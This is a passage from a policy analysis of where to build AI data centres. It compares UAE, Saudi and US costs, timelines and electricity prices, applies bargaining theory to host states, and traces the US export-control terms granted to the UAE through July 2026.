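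Even the two months are uncertain. For the United States, the researchers began with 20 large projects from Epoch AI's database. Those that generated their own power took an average of 13 months to start running, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because the queues for grid connections are getting longer and the database may over-represent unusually fast projects. The adjustment was reasonable, but without it the American average would be 19 months, three months shorter than the UAE's. The Emirati figure rests largely on a forecast for Stargate UAE, OpenAI's part of the Abu Dhabi campus, whose first phase Epoch AI expects to be complete in January 2028. The researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines for countries other than the United States.

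The model also assumes that a chip earns the same amount wherever it is. A 5% rise in revenue would add about 8.5% to a site's value, so a site in Abu Dhabi that earned 2% less than an American one would lose its whole advantage. The researchers found that Amazon's and Google's prices for older Nvidia chips in January 2026 differed by no more than 10% across most of the countries. A difference within that range could still change which of the top two countries is the better investment.

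### If American projects slip by a year

Longer delays would change the ranking much more. If a typical American project took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and the UAE's advantage over the United States would grow from 3.5% to roughly 9%. If American projects instead took nine months less, the United States would rank first.

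India is fifth in the model despite its low construction costs, but would come second if it could build a year faster. Germany takes 20 months longer than the UAE, and the model's figure for an 18-month delay suggests that this costs an investor about a tenth of a site's value. The UAE's speed is worth far more to a company choosing between Abu Dhabi and Frankfurt than to one choosing between Abu Dhabi and Texas. Most of the companies that build on the largest scale are American, and for them Texas is the relevant alternative.

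### Similar costs, and cheaper power in America

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also compares a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in the United States and the UAE, and finds similar total costs. The American site benefits from cheaper energy, a more favourable climate and an established data centre industry, but its buildings are more expensive and permits take longer to get. The paper concludes that, if these estimates are roughly right, intrinsically lower costs are not the reason American companies are going to the UAE. It suggests that the interest might instead come from subsidies, business that an investment would open up, or a wish to hedge against delays at home.

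The Carnegie researchers agree with GovAI about costs. GovAI compared only what the sites cost to build and run, while the Carnegie model also counts revenue and when it arrives. If two data centres cost the same, the one that opens first will therefore be worth more.

GovAI did not compare how long it takes to connect an especially large site to the grid, a difference that might favour the UAE. At 100 megawatts, an American company can avoid the queue by installing gas turbines. This is harder for a site of several gigawatts, because turbines are scarce and few contractors have run them on that scale. Abu Dhabi's campus is meant to be fifty times the size of the site in either study, so the UAE's advantage could be larger than the studies suggest. Delays would also cost more at that size, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that most costs rise in proportion to a site's size. A month's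 delay at a one-gigawatt site would therefore cost around half a billion dollars. But when GovAI made its comparison, nobody had built a site of even 100 megawatts in the UAE.

Published electricity prices make GovAI's finding that energy is cheaper in America plausible. *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025) gives the Saudi tariffs. The UAE tariffs are from two local utilities, ADDC's *Rates And Tariffs 2025* for Abu Dhabi and DEWA's *Slab Tariff* for Dubai. The American average is from the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), and the Houston price is the one Newkirk and colleagues use.

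| Electricity price | US cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, cloud computing | 4.8 |
| Saudi Arabia, industrial | 5.3 |
| Abu Dhabi, commercial | 5.4 |
| Houston, industrial | 5.5 |
| Abu Dhabi, large industrial user running day and night | 7.8 |
| United States, industrial average, August 2026 | 9.6 |
| Dubai, industrial, with fuel surcharge | 12.0 |

Companies pay less for electricity in Houston than a large industrial user pays in Abu Dhabi, where ADDC charges 27 fils (7.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour for most of the year and 36.6 fils (10 cents) during the day in summer. A data centre in Abu Dhabi also needs more power for cooling. With a commercial licence instead of an industrial one, it would pay about the same as in Houston. Gulf electricity is cheaper than the American average, which rose by 7.3% in a year, but companies choose where to build, so local prices matter more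 than the average.

Large data centres may not end up paying these prices. Saudi Arabia has not yet decided on a tariff for them. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi To Launch Dedicated Power Tariff For AI Data Centre Expansion*, Abu Dhabi is preparing one that would protect other customers from higher energy costs, which suggests it does not intend to give the power away.

Even a large difference in electricity prices is worth only a few months' time to an investor. The Carnegie model assumes that an American site pays 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each extra cent lowers the site's value by roughly $60 million, about as much as a month's delay. Paying the Saudi rate of 4.8 cents instead would be worth about $160 million to an investor, slightly less than the cost of opening three months late.

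### The Saudi claim of 30%

Saudi Arabia's supporters claim a much larger saving. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks reports an estimate by KAPSARC, a Saudi energy think tank, that the kingdom's low tariffs reduce the lifetime cost of a data centre by 30%. But Alshehri and colleagues, who wrote the KAPSARC paper, give the figure as "up to 30%" and took it from a trade website.

The price of chips makes a 30% saving very unlikely. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that installing one Nvidia rack in a data centre costs $4.5 million, including about $3 million for the rack and only $240,000 for the building. Running it costs another $190,000 a year. Over four years, the working life that the Carnegie researchers assume for chips, the total comes to about $5.3 million, and 30% of that is nearly $1.6 million. A rack costs much the same everywhere, so the other $2.3 million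 would have to fall by 70%. Free electricity, maintenance and staff would save only about 14% of the total.

The KAPSARC researchers' model also suggests a smaller advantage. When they doubled the Saudi tariff to 9.6 cents, almost exactly the American industrial average, the lifetime cost of computing rose by at least 10%. They also compared their result with an earlier international estimate. After adjusting for chip efficiency, they put the Saudi cost at $1.07 per billion billion calculations, only about 3% below the middle of the $1.00 to $1.20 range elsewhere.

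Their model probably overstates the importance of electricity as well. It assumes that a data centre costs $10,000 per kilowatt to build, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for a site full of AI chips. With more realistic hardware costs, electricity would make up a smaller share of the total, so cheap power would reduce the total by a smaller percentage. The researchers also conclude that cutting electricity tariffs further would bring only limited benefits, and that the kingdom should concentrate on keeping its machines efficient and well used.

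The 30% makes more sense as a discount on electricity. A report by the consultancy Roland Berger, cited by Middle East Eye, puts Saudi commercial power prices 30 to 50% below the global average. This discount could become expensive for the state. Data centres used less than 1% of Saudi electricity in 2024, but could use 11.6% by 2030 if the industry grows as fast as the government hopes. Marks argues that the state can easily cover the gap between the tariff and the real cost of generation at the 2024 share, but that at 11.6% it may have to pass the cost on to households, industry or the data centres themselves.

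### Where the speed comes from

The Carnegie timelines leave out most of the approval process. They start once a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of power, because the earlier stages are hard to measure and often confidential. If a government grants permits in a week instead of a year, the 22-month figure therefore reflects little or none of the time saved. The comparison may be unfair to the UAE, since a year saved before construction is worth as much to an investor as a year saved during it.

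Whether building in the UAE saves a company a year depends on where else it could build. In January 2025 Crusoe, which operates OpenAI's site at Abilene, applied to the Texas authorities for permission to run ten gas turbines and got it eleven days later. The first phase was running within sixteen months of the start of construction. In Indiana, Amazon went through the construction and air-quality permits for Anthropic's data centre at the same time, and had nearly 500 megawatts online within eighteen months. An industry operator told the Carnegie researchers that developers usually pursue permits at several sites at once, or buy land from specialists who already have them, so getting power tends to delay them longer than getting permits. Permits matter more in places like California, but a company in a hurry can build in another state.

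After the permits, Abu Dhabi's main advantage is control of the electricity system. According to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a single state-owned company, EWEC, is the only buyer and supplier of power in the emirate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Emirati officials can tell state utilities to put AI projects first. In the United States, a large grid connection may involve several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. A ruler who orders a utility to serve one customer first is using the state's ownership of the company, not relaxing a rule, so a government that had sold its utilities could not do the same by repealing regulations.

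The UAE also had spare electricity. Karen Young, an energy researcher at Columbia University, told MEED that its leaders had been "extremely prescient" to invest in nuclear plants years earlier. She said such expensive projects are easier to permit and build there because funding and decision-making are concentrated. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of permitting from the effect of money.

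Zawya reports that EWEC and two other Abu Dhabi energy companies, TAQA and Masdar, are investing 36 billion dirhams ($9.8 billion) in energy supply. One project, a one-gigawatt plant at Al Dhafra intended for data centres, costs 3.6 billion dirhams (about $1 billion). TAQA owns all of it, but banks are lending about 85% of the money, according to Khaleej Times' *Taqa, EWEC announce financial closing for 1GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* (2025). The plant costs less than 3% of what it would take to build and equip a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so any company that can afford the chips can afford the power station. But it may not be able to get the equipment. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028, and North American buyers wait more than two years on average for a large transformer. A host that already has spare capacity can avoid much of this wait, whatever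 its permit rules are.

### How easily a rival could catch up

Permissive rules therefore account for only a small part of the UAE's measured lead over the United States. The two months are worth about 1% of a site's value and come mostly from the state's control of the power system. Tax may explain much of the remaining 2.5%. It counts as regulatory arbitrage in the broad sense, but another government can match a tax rate in a single budget. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data centre operators. The Carnegie researchers left it out of their ranking because it was not yet in effect, but they think it could lift India above the United States.

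Faster permits are also fairly easy to copy. Finland handles several permits in parallel, and France has picked out sites where much of the preparation is complete. Texas lets new power plants connect before the grid operator has finished upgrading the lines, if they cut their output when the lines are full. Connecting a project this way takes two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the rest of the country. Even a modest fee can shorten the queue. People in the industry told the Carnegie researchers that developers drop two-thirds of data centres' requests for power when they have to pay to stay in line.

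A surplus of electricity takes much longer to create, and few democracies would bring their utilities back under state ownership to attract data centre companies. Faster approval also creates risks for people other than the investor. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that shorter reviews can miss environmental damage and that hurried grid connections can strain old equipment. They also see a risk of power cuts in the UAE itself if planners do not strengthen the network in time.

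Abu Dhabi's lack of public opposition may be the hardest thing for a democracy to copy. Texas can match Abu Dhabi's permits only as long as Texans are willing to live near data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new American data centres. The Carnegie researchers think it is unlikely to take effect, but they say the public hostility behind it is genuine and that lawsuits and local resistance can delay a project for years.

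## Who holds the bargaining power, and how does it shift?

A company that could build almost as quickly in Texas has little to lose if its talks with Abu Dhabi fail. Economists call a party's alternative to a deal its outside option, and it sets the least the party will accept. Abu Dhabi has an outside option too, since it could lease the site to somebody else or spend the money on something other than data centres.

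### How two parties divide a gain

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets out the standard theory of how two rational parties divide what they gain by agreeing. Nash measured each side's gain relative to its position without a deal, and set four conditions. No other deal can be better for both sides, and the two must gain equally if their situations are the same. The division also must not depend on the units used to measure each side's gains, or on options the parties would have rejected anyway. The only division that meets all four conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two gains.

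For example, suppose a site abroad is worth $200 million more to a company than its best alternative, and hosting it is worth $300 million to the state, so a deal creates $500 million. If the state pays the company *t* million dollars, the company gains 200 + *t* and the state gains 300 − *t*. Under Nash's rule, the state pays the amount that maximizes the product of these gains, which is $50 million, perhaps as a tax break or cheap power. Each side then ends up $250 million better off. The gains are equal under Nash's rule whenever the parties can pay each other in money.

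Nash assumed that both sides bargain equally well and know each other's preferences, which is rarely true of a developer and a royal court. His conditions are also open to dispute. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) chose different ones and derived a rule that divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have hoped for. In the example, both rules give each side $250 million. But if a law stopped the host from paying more than $100 million, the company could never gain more than $300 million, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would cut its share to $187.5 million. Nash's rule would still give it $250 million, because the host could still make the $50 million payment this requires.

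Bargaining power also depends on patience. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied parties who take turns making offers and settle either because delay hurts them or because the talks might collapse. When these pressures are slight, the result is close to Nash's bargaining solution, as long as the calculation accounts for how much each side wants to settle. A developer that loses heavily from each month's delay will probably accept less than one in no hurry, as will a host paying interest on an empty building.

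### A rival host

Suppose that a second state offers an identical site. If the first offers the company $50 million, the second can offer $60 million and still gain $240 million. The bidding stops only when one of them offers $300 million, which is all the data centre is worth to it. The company then gains the full $500 million and the winning state gains nothing.

Real hosts are never identical, and a host can keep whatever advantage it has over the next best one. If the data centre were worth only $200 million to the second state, the first could win by paying slightly more than that and keep nearly $100 million. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) note in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that such contests, which they call "locational tournaments", had become common among cities trying to attract foreign companies.

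### A government at the chokepoint

A third party can claim a share of the gain if it controls something the others need. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how governments get into this position. Businesses looking for efficiency build global networks, which come to run through a few hubs because newcomers tend to connect where others already have. In the 1970s, for example, a group of banks replaced telegrams and telex with SWIFT, a shared system for sending payment instructions. By 2016, about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

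A government with authority over a network hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require suitable domestic laws. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, but American law let the government use the internet only to collect information, not to exclude other countries. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines this kind of power as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

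Advanced AI chips fit Farrell and Newman's theory well, because most are Nvidia's and need an American export licence. *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) points out that licences and cloud contracts can also make administrators' privileges and access to models subject to audit, which can let Washington see what happens inside a foreign data centre. Land, electricity and permits fit much less well, because the theory excludes commodities that many suppliers sell without a shared network, and several states can supply a site with power.

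We can see what a chokepoint is worth by returning to the example with a single host and adding a home government whose consent is required. We assume the project itself neither benefits nor harms the government. The project needs all three parties, so an equal division gives each about $167 million. This requires the host to pay the government $133 million and the company to pay it $33 million.

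| Invented example | Payments | Company's gain | Host's gain | Home government's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | Host pays company $50m | $250m | $250m | – |
| Two identical hosts | Winning host pays company $300m | $500m | $0 | – |
| One host, consent required | Host pays government $133m; company pays government $33m | $167m | $167m | $167m |
| Two identical hosts, consent required | Winning host pays government $250m and company $50m | $250m | $0 | $250m |

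A host does worst when it faces a rival, and a home government that controls the chips then shares the proceeds with the company.

Governments can ask for investment in return for export licences, though they rarely sell them for cash. According to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), Saudi Arabia pledged up to $1 trillion of investment in the United States when it secured its 18,000 Nvidia chips in May 2025. The pledge cost the kingdom far less than that, because it will own whatever it buys and might have bought much of it anyway. *Nvidia in the Gulf* also argues that Gulf rulers expect American help in staying in power, and calls their AI investment "protection money". If that is right, Washington can bargain by withholding that help as well as export licences.

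Nash's original theory left out this sort of pressure by assuming that neither side could hurt the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases in which the parties can make threats, where a party does better if it can do a lot of damage while losing little itself. The US government loses very little by delaying a shipment of chips, and Nvidia can usually find another buyer.

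### When the money is in the ground

Bargaining power can shift after construction starts, as Raymond Vernon, an American scholar of multinational companies, described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). In Eden and colleagues' account of the theory, a company that has not yet invested can choose among several countries, so the host has to offer generous terms. Once the company has built a mine or an oil well, the asset cannot be moved. The host can then raise taxes, add conditions or seize the asset, and it needs the company less as local firms learn the business. Vernon called the original deal an "obsolescing bargain".

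In the example with one host, suppose the company has spent $150 million on things it would lose if it left. If the two sides renegotiate and again split the gain equally, the host gets half of that amount, $75 million, on top of what it got in the first deal. The company now pays the host $25 million instead of receiving $50 million.

Vernon's theory was meant to explain the nationalisations of the time. When Chile took over its copper mines in 1971, the American company Anaconda got no compensation, while Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got back almost all of its investment. But later studies reviewed by Eden and colleagues found that bargains were much more durable in manufacturing, particularly in high technology. In Mexico, the government had the most bargaining power before foreign carmakers arrived. Afterwards, the carmakers' ties to local suppliers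 and the promise of new technology made them harder to pressure.

An AI data centre is more like the Mexican car factories than the Chilean mines. Most of the money goes into hardware, which newer chips may overtake within five to seven years, according to Phenomenal World. A host that seized a data centre would own ageing machines and would need American permission to replace them. Unlike a mine owner, whose bargaining power only declines, the company therefore regains bargaining power with each generation of chips.

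The host can more easily reduce its dependence on the tenant's software and models. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes K2 Think, a model that an Abu Dhabi university and G42 built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers ran it on hardware from the American company Cerebras. A host can keep using an open model after a dispute with the model's developer, but it still needs chips to run it.

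Vernon's theory also assumes that the foreigner owns the asset. Marks describes Saudi Arabia as a landlord that provides the building and the power, while the tenant brings chips, models and customers. In that arrangement the host state has also sunk a lot of money, and it is left with a power plant and an empty hall if the tenant leaves. In the same invented example, if the host would also lose $150 million when the company left, the two losses would cancel out and neither side would gain from renegotiating.

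Marks nevertheless thinks the landlord is in a strong position, because the tenant's data, model weights and customer relationships are on the landlord's property and would be expensive to move. This applies more to a cloud provider with local customers than to a developer training a model. The developer can copy its weights to another site over a cable, though it would have difficulty finding a site with enough power. Marks also calls inference "migratory and price sensitive", which fits badly with the idea that tenants cannot leave.

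A host has less power to demand better terms when few other customers want its data centres. According to Marks, American developers have already committed to other suppliers for most of their training compute through 2027, so Saudi Arabia may not attract enough Western customers to fill the capacity it is building. Chinese developers would be the natural replacements, but the US government would object.

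Treaties may also restrain a host. Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that international investment agreements now protect investors who do not want to renegotiate, so governments have to get the first contract right and provide in it for future events. For a data centre, these would include a new generation of chips and a change in the price of power. Vernon's theory probably still applies to a company that owns its building and depends on local customers, but when a state builds at its own expense for a tenant on a short lease, bargaining power may shift to the tenant instead.

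### What the host can still refuse

A host can credibly threaten to refuse a tenant more land and power, though a threat to switch off what the tenant already runs is hard to believe. Most of Abu Dhabi's five-gigawatt campus has yet to be built, so a company that hopes to expand there has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who allocate land and power. The host can also decline to renew a lease, or renew it at a higher price, without breaking any promise.

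Refusing capital is easier still, because a fund that skips one company's funding round can invest the money elsewhere. Phenomenal World cites reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been trying to raise $50 billion or more from the largest Gulf funds since early 2026. By comparison, *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that sovereign investors worldwide spent $66 billion on AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. A company that needs so much money from so few funds has to take their demands seriously, but the threat of withholding capital gives the funds little leverage over a company as profitable as Google.

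Gulf states can also threaten to work with China, an option they have used in negotiations but not taken up. War on the Rocks describes how the Biden administration's rules added reviews and paperwork for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Huawei, the Chinese technology group, had opened a cloud data centre in Riyadh, which Saudi and Emirati buyers could point to when they asked American suppliers for firmer deadlines or a lower price. The article acknowledges no documented wave of customers leaving, as one would expect if the Chinese option was mainly a bargaining chip.

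Huawei is a credible alternative for a ministry that needs cloud services, but less so for a campus of several gigawatts. Soliman's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) says that China could not yet make and export advanced chips on that scale, though the gap might close in a few years. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, an opinion piece that opposes the Gulf deals, also says that Beijing had no significantly better offer to make. In 2026 Soliman still argued that the Gulf states could pursue their plans through China, though the route would be longer and more complex. The Gulf states can ask more of Washington as Chinese chips improve.

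A state weakens this threat when it fulfils its side of a deal first. The UAE's G42 had to give up its Huawei partnerships to get Microsoft's investment in 2024. Saudi Arabia kept Huawei in its 5G network and has so far avoided a similar condition. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* suggests that Saudi Arabia may be too important to Washington to be treated the same way. Saudi Arabia can also still offer to drop Huawei, whereas the UAE has already made its concession and must rely on the United States to keep supplying what it was promised in return.

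### When permissive rules are worth something

A permissive rule improves a host's position only while its rivals lack it. If one of the two identical hosts adopts a rule that makes its site worth another $50 million to the company, it can win the contract and keep $50 million for itself. If the other host copies the rule, both hosts again keep nothing, and the company gets the $50 million.

The company's home state can remove the advantage by making it easier to build at home. In July 2025, two months after visiting the Gulf, President Trump declared data centres critical national security infrastructure and told federal agencies to speed up permits for them, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. The order can do little about local opposition or a shortage of transformers, but in the Carnegie model, saving nine months is enough to put the United States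 ahead of the UAE. The threatened US tax on foreign data centres would also make a Gulf site less valuable to an American company.

Permissive rules become much more valuable when a company cannot build at home. If a moratorium or a decade-long wait for power made the foreign site worth $600 million more than the next best alternative, instead of $200 million, a deal with a single host would create $900 million. Each side would gain $450 million, and the company would pay the host $150 million for permission to build. If a home government also had to consent, each of the three parties would gain $300 million, nearly twice as much as in the $200 million case.

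CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that the United States is moving in this direction. It cites a projection that data centres' share of American energy use, 4.4% in 2023, will triple by 2028, and says that permit problems and crowded grids are increasing the pressure to build abroad. Essaid's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (November 2026) suggested that uncertainty over US policy and turmoil at Nvidia could give Gulf technology companies an edge. Both may be right about the pressure, but it helps every country with spare power. LCRS Politica lists Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway among the more reliable places for American companies to go.

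Congestion in America helps the Gulf most if it is severe enough that other hosts also fill up. Companies would then have to bid for sites, and a host that could approve projects quickly could charge for that speed. In a milder shortage, several hosts would still compete for each tenant, and most of the extra value would go to the tenant and the US government.

### The Gulf states as rivals

The closest rivals are neighbouring Gulf states. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) ranks the UAE well ahead in AI, followed by Saudi Arabia and then Qatar, but their offers are similar. In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both continuing with their building plans and promoting themselves as reliable sources of land and plentiful power. Both also depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI. Individual contracts can be small compared with the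 plans. In October, Humain added 84 megawatts to its Nvidia deal, including 50 for a single unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Political ambition makes the bidding more expensive. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) says that the Gulf's importance to the United States no longer rests only on oil, shipping lanes and military bases. If rulers believe this, they will value a data centre well above the rent it brings in, and each will be willing to pay more to keep it from the other. In the example, the company would then get more than $300 million from the bidding.

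*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* contrasts this rivalry with OPEC, through which the same states have at times coordinated their oil policy. It argues that by building in parallel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia divide the region's leverage over technology companies. In the invented example, two hosts that agreed to offer no more than $50 million would keep $250 million between them on each project, instead of nothing.

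The agreement might not last, because a host that secretly offered $51 million would win the whole project and gain $249 million, twice its half of the shared gain. The two states could reduce this temptation by taking turns or owning the sites jointly, but the UAE, which has the lead, would have to give up business it expects to win anyway. Hosts outside the Gulf could also undercut them. Soliman estimates that the six Gulf monarchies could account for 5–10% of new AI chip deployments over the next decade, whereas they supply 28% of the world's crude oil exports and don't need their customers' permission to pump oil.

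A joint approach to Washington looks more promising than a price agreement against the companies. If the United States offered every Gulf state the same licence conditions, none of them could get ahead by conceding more than its neighbours. Soliman proposes a formal agreement between the United States and the six monarchies, in which the Gulf would provide energy and capital in exchange for guaranteed access to chips. Saudi Arabia might then have to accept the restrictions on Chinese technology that it has so far avoided, so it would want something in return.

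Soliman's timetable would also limit what the monarchies could gain. He advises them to build national capacity as fast as they can and connect it later, because waiting for all six to agree could stall everything. That is sensible advice for getting data centres built, but by the time the states began to act together, each would have negotiated its own chip licences and signed its own tenants. The UAE had already made its deal with Washington in May 2025.

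## What did the UAE obtain from the United States, and on what terms?

In July 2026 the United States let the UAE's government, two Emirati companies and eight American ones bring advanced AI chips into the Emirates without an export licence. No other Gulf state had terms as good. During more than two years of negotiations, the UAE gave up a Chinese supplier, promised a very large sum of money and accepted American security standards. The Emirati companies' permission lapses in April 2027 unless Washington renews it.

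### Microsoft buys into G42

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft (2024) announced that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and that G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The two companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for software developers in the region.

G42 is unlikely to have needed the cash from Microsoft's investment. Its owners already included Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to The Financial Express, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the brother of the UAE's president. It gained something more valuable in a partner that could get American chips into the country. G42's use of Huawei equipment was an obstacle. SiliconANGLE (2024) cites a Financial Times report that the investment "required negotiation" with the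 Biden administration, and that G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure. The New York Times reported that G42 would also stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) gives the removal of Huawei as the reason for the administration's approval.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the American and Emirati governments helped to shape but are not parties to. According to Microsoft (2025), it binds the two companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and to check who their customers are. Microsoft showed drafts to Republicans and Democrats in Congress and changed the text in response.

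G42 thus made its main concessions at the start. The agreement could not license any chips, because only the Commerce Department can do that. Microsoft obtained licences under Biden and used them to build up its own chips in the UAE, equivalent to 21,500 A100s (the A100 is a 2020 Nvidia chip that Microsoft uses as a unit of measurement).

### The May 2025 framework

In March 2025, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, equal to 45% of the capital that the six Gulf monarchies together sent abroad in 2024. The US government values the UAE's existing direct investment in America at over $1 trillion, so the UAE would have to more than double that investment to keep its pledge. Such a pledge is not enforceable in court, but the US government can withhold licences if the money is slow to arrive.

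Trump visited Abu Dhabi that May and unveiled the five-gigawatt campus with the UAE's president. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips many of them, including the UAE, could buy. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, starting with one gigawatt, and several American companies would help operate it. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the power.

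The same announcement reserves the campus's compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The UAE promised strict measures to stop chips reaching unauthorised users and agreed to work with the United States to verify customers' identities. Abu Dhabi was therefore offering land and power mainly to American tenants, under rules that Washington had helped to write.

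Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. In return, the UAE undertook to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Matching the full five-gigawatt campus would cost about $190 billion on Epoch AI's estimate, or about 14% of the $1.4 trillion. The wording is loose enough that MGX's share in the purchase of the American operator Aligned might count towards this commitment, although buying an existing company does not itself add capacity.

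A week after the presidents' announcement, G42 and OpenAI presented Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the campus. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank were also partners. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

None of this was enough to get chips shipped. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which shares two authors with the Carnegie cost model, points out that dropping the Diffusion Rule left older Biden-era rules in place. Those rules still required exporters to get the Commerce Department's approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

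### Fourteen months of licences

Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* reports that months after the visit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had yet to issue any export licences under the framework. Microsoft got the first licence in September 2025. It covered chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, nearly three times what the company had accumulated under Biden, and came with stricter security conditions. The chips are Nvidia's much newer GB300s, so the actual number of chips is far smaller.

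In November Microsoft had still not shipped them. ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* quotes Smith as saying that the chips would ship "in a matter of months" and go into Microsoft's own data centres. None of the $15.2 billion that Microsoft plans to spend in the UAE between 2023 and 2029 is for Stargate UAE. Smith told Semafor that Microsoft's work to meet the security requirements would make it easier for other American cloud companies to expand in the UAE, and eventually for G42 to obtain its own chips.

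That same month, the Commerce Department also cleared G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. Just Security estimated that this was enough for a 100-megawatt data centre. It was about a third of what G42 had wanted for a single year. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and reportedly approved the sale only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The State Department hinted that it still had concerns about giving the UAE sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated the intelligence agencies' warnings about the country's relationship with China. By early July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch", the size of which has not been published.

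The UAE was in a weak position during these fourteen months, because Washington could release chips a few thousand at a time and ask about the investments before each release. Saudi Arabia had kept Huawei but received approval in November for the same number of chips as G42, so any better treatment the UAE earned by dropping Huawei did not show in the number of chips.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

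The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts countries into groups that help determine which controlled goods exporters can send there without an individual licence. The UAE was in a fairly ordinary group, B, but BIS also had it in D:3, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missiles. These two listings had some minor effects. For example, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a missile-controlled drone at an Emirati trade fair.

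On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from both D groups to A:5, which includes many traditional US allies in Europe and Asia (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register). The Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception lets exporters send A:5 countries many sensitive goods, including some military items and satellites, and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power. In the UAE, however, BIS limited STA to recipients on a new list of approved organisations.

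AI chips are restricted separately. BIS currently enforces its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only in certain D groups, including D:4, and against companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would therefore have exempted the whole country from the requirement. BIS prevented this by stating that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE, and it named the country in the rule for a less powerful class of AI chips. A shipment is exempt from licensing only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list.

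| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | Ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No end date |
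| MGX | No | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" its applications |
| Any other company | No | No | Can ask BIS to add it to the list |

The American companies got the better terms. Their approval has no end date, and they can use STA to import security equipment for their data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras. G42, which is building the campus, cannot use STA. Although MGX owns part of Anthropic, Anthropic is not on the list and would have to apply before importing its own chips without a licence.

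BIS's explanation of the G42 deadline differs slightly from the regulation. According to the explanation, G42 and Core42 must apply for a new approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Under the regulation, their permission expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so becoming American would not be enough without that notice. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that BIS did not define what it means to "become US companies", which the ownership talks will have to settle. An expiry would stop new deliveries, but G42 could presumably keep the chips it had already installed, which gives it a reason to import as many as it can before the deadline.

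### How free is the access?

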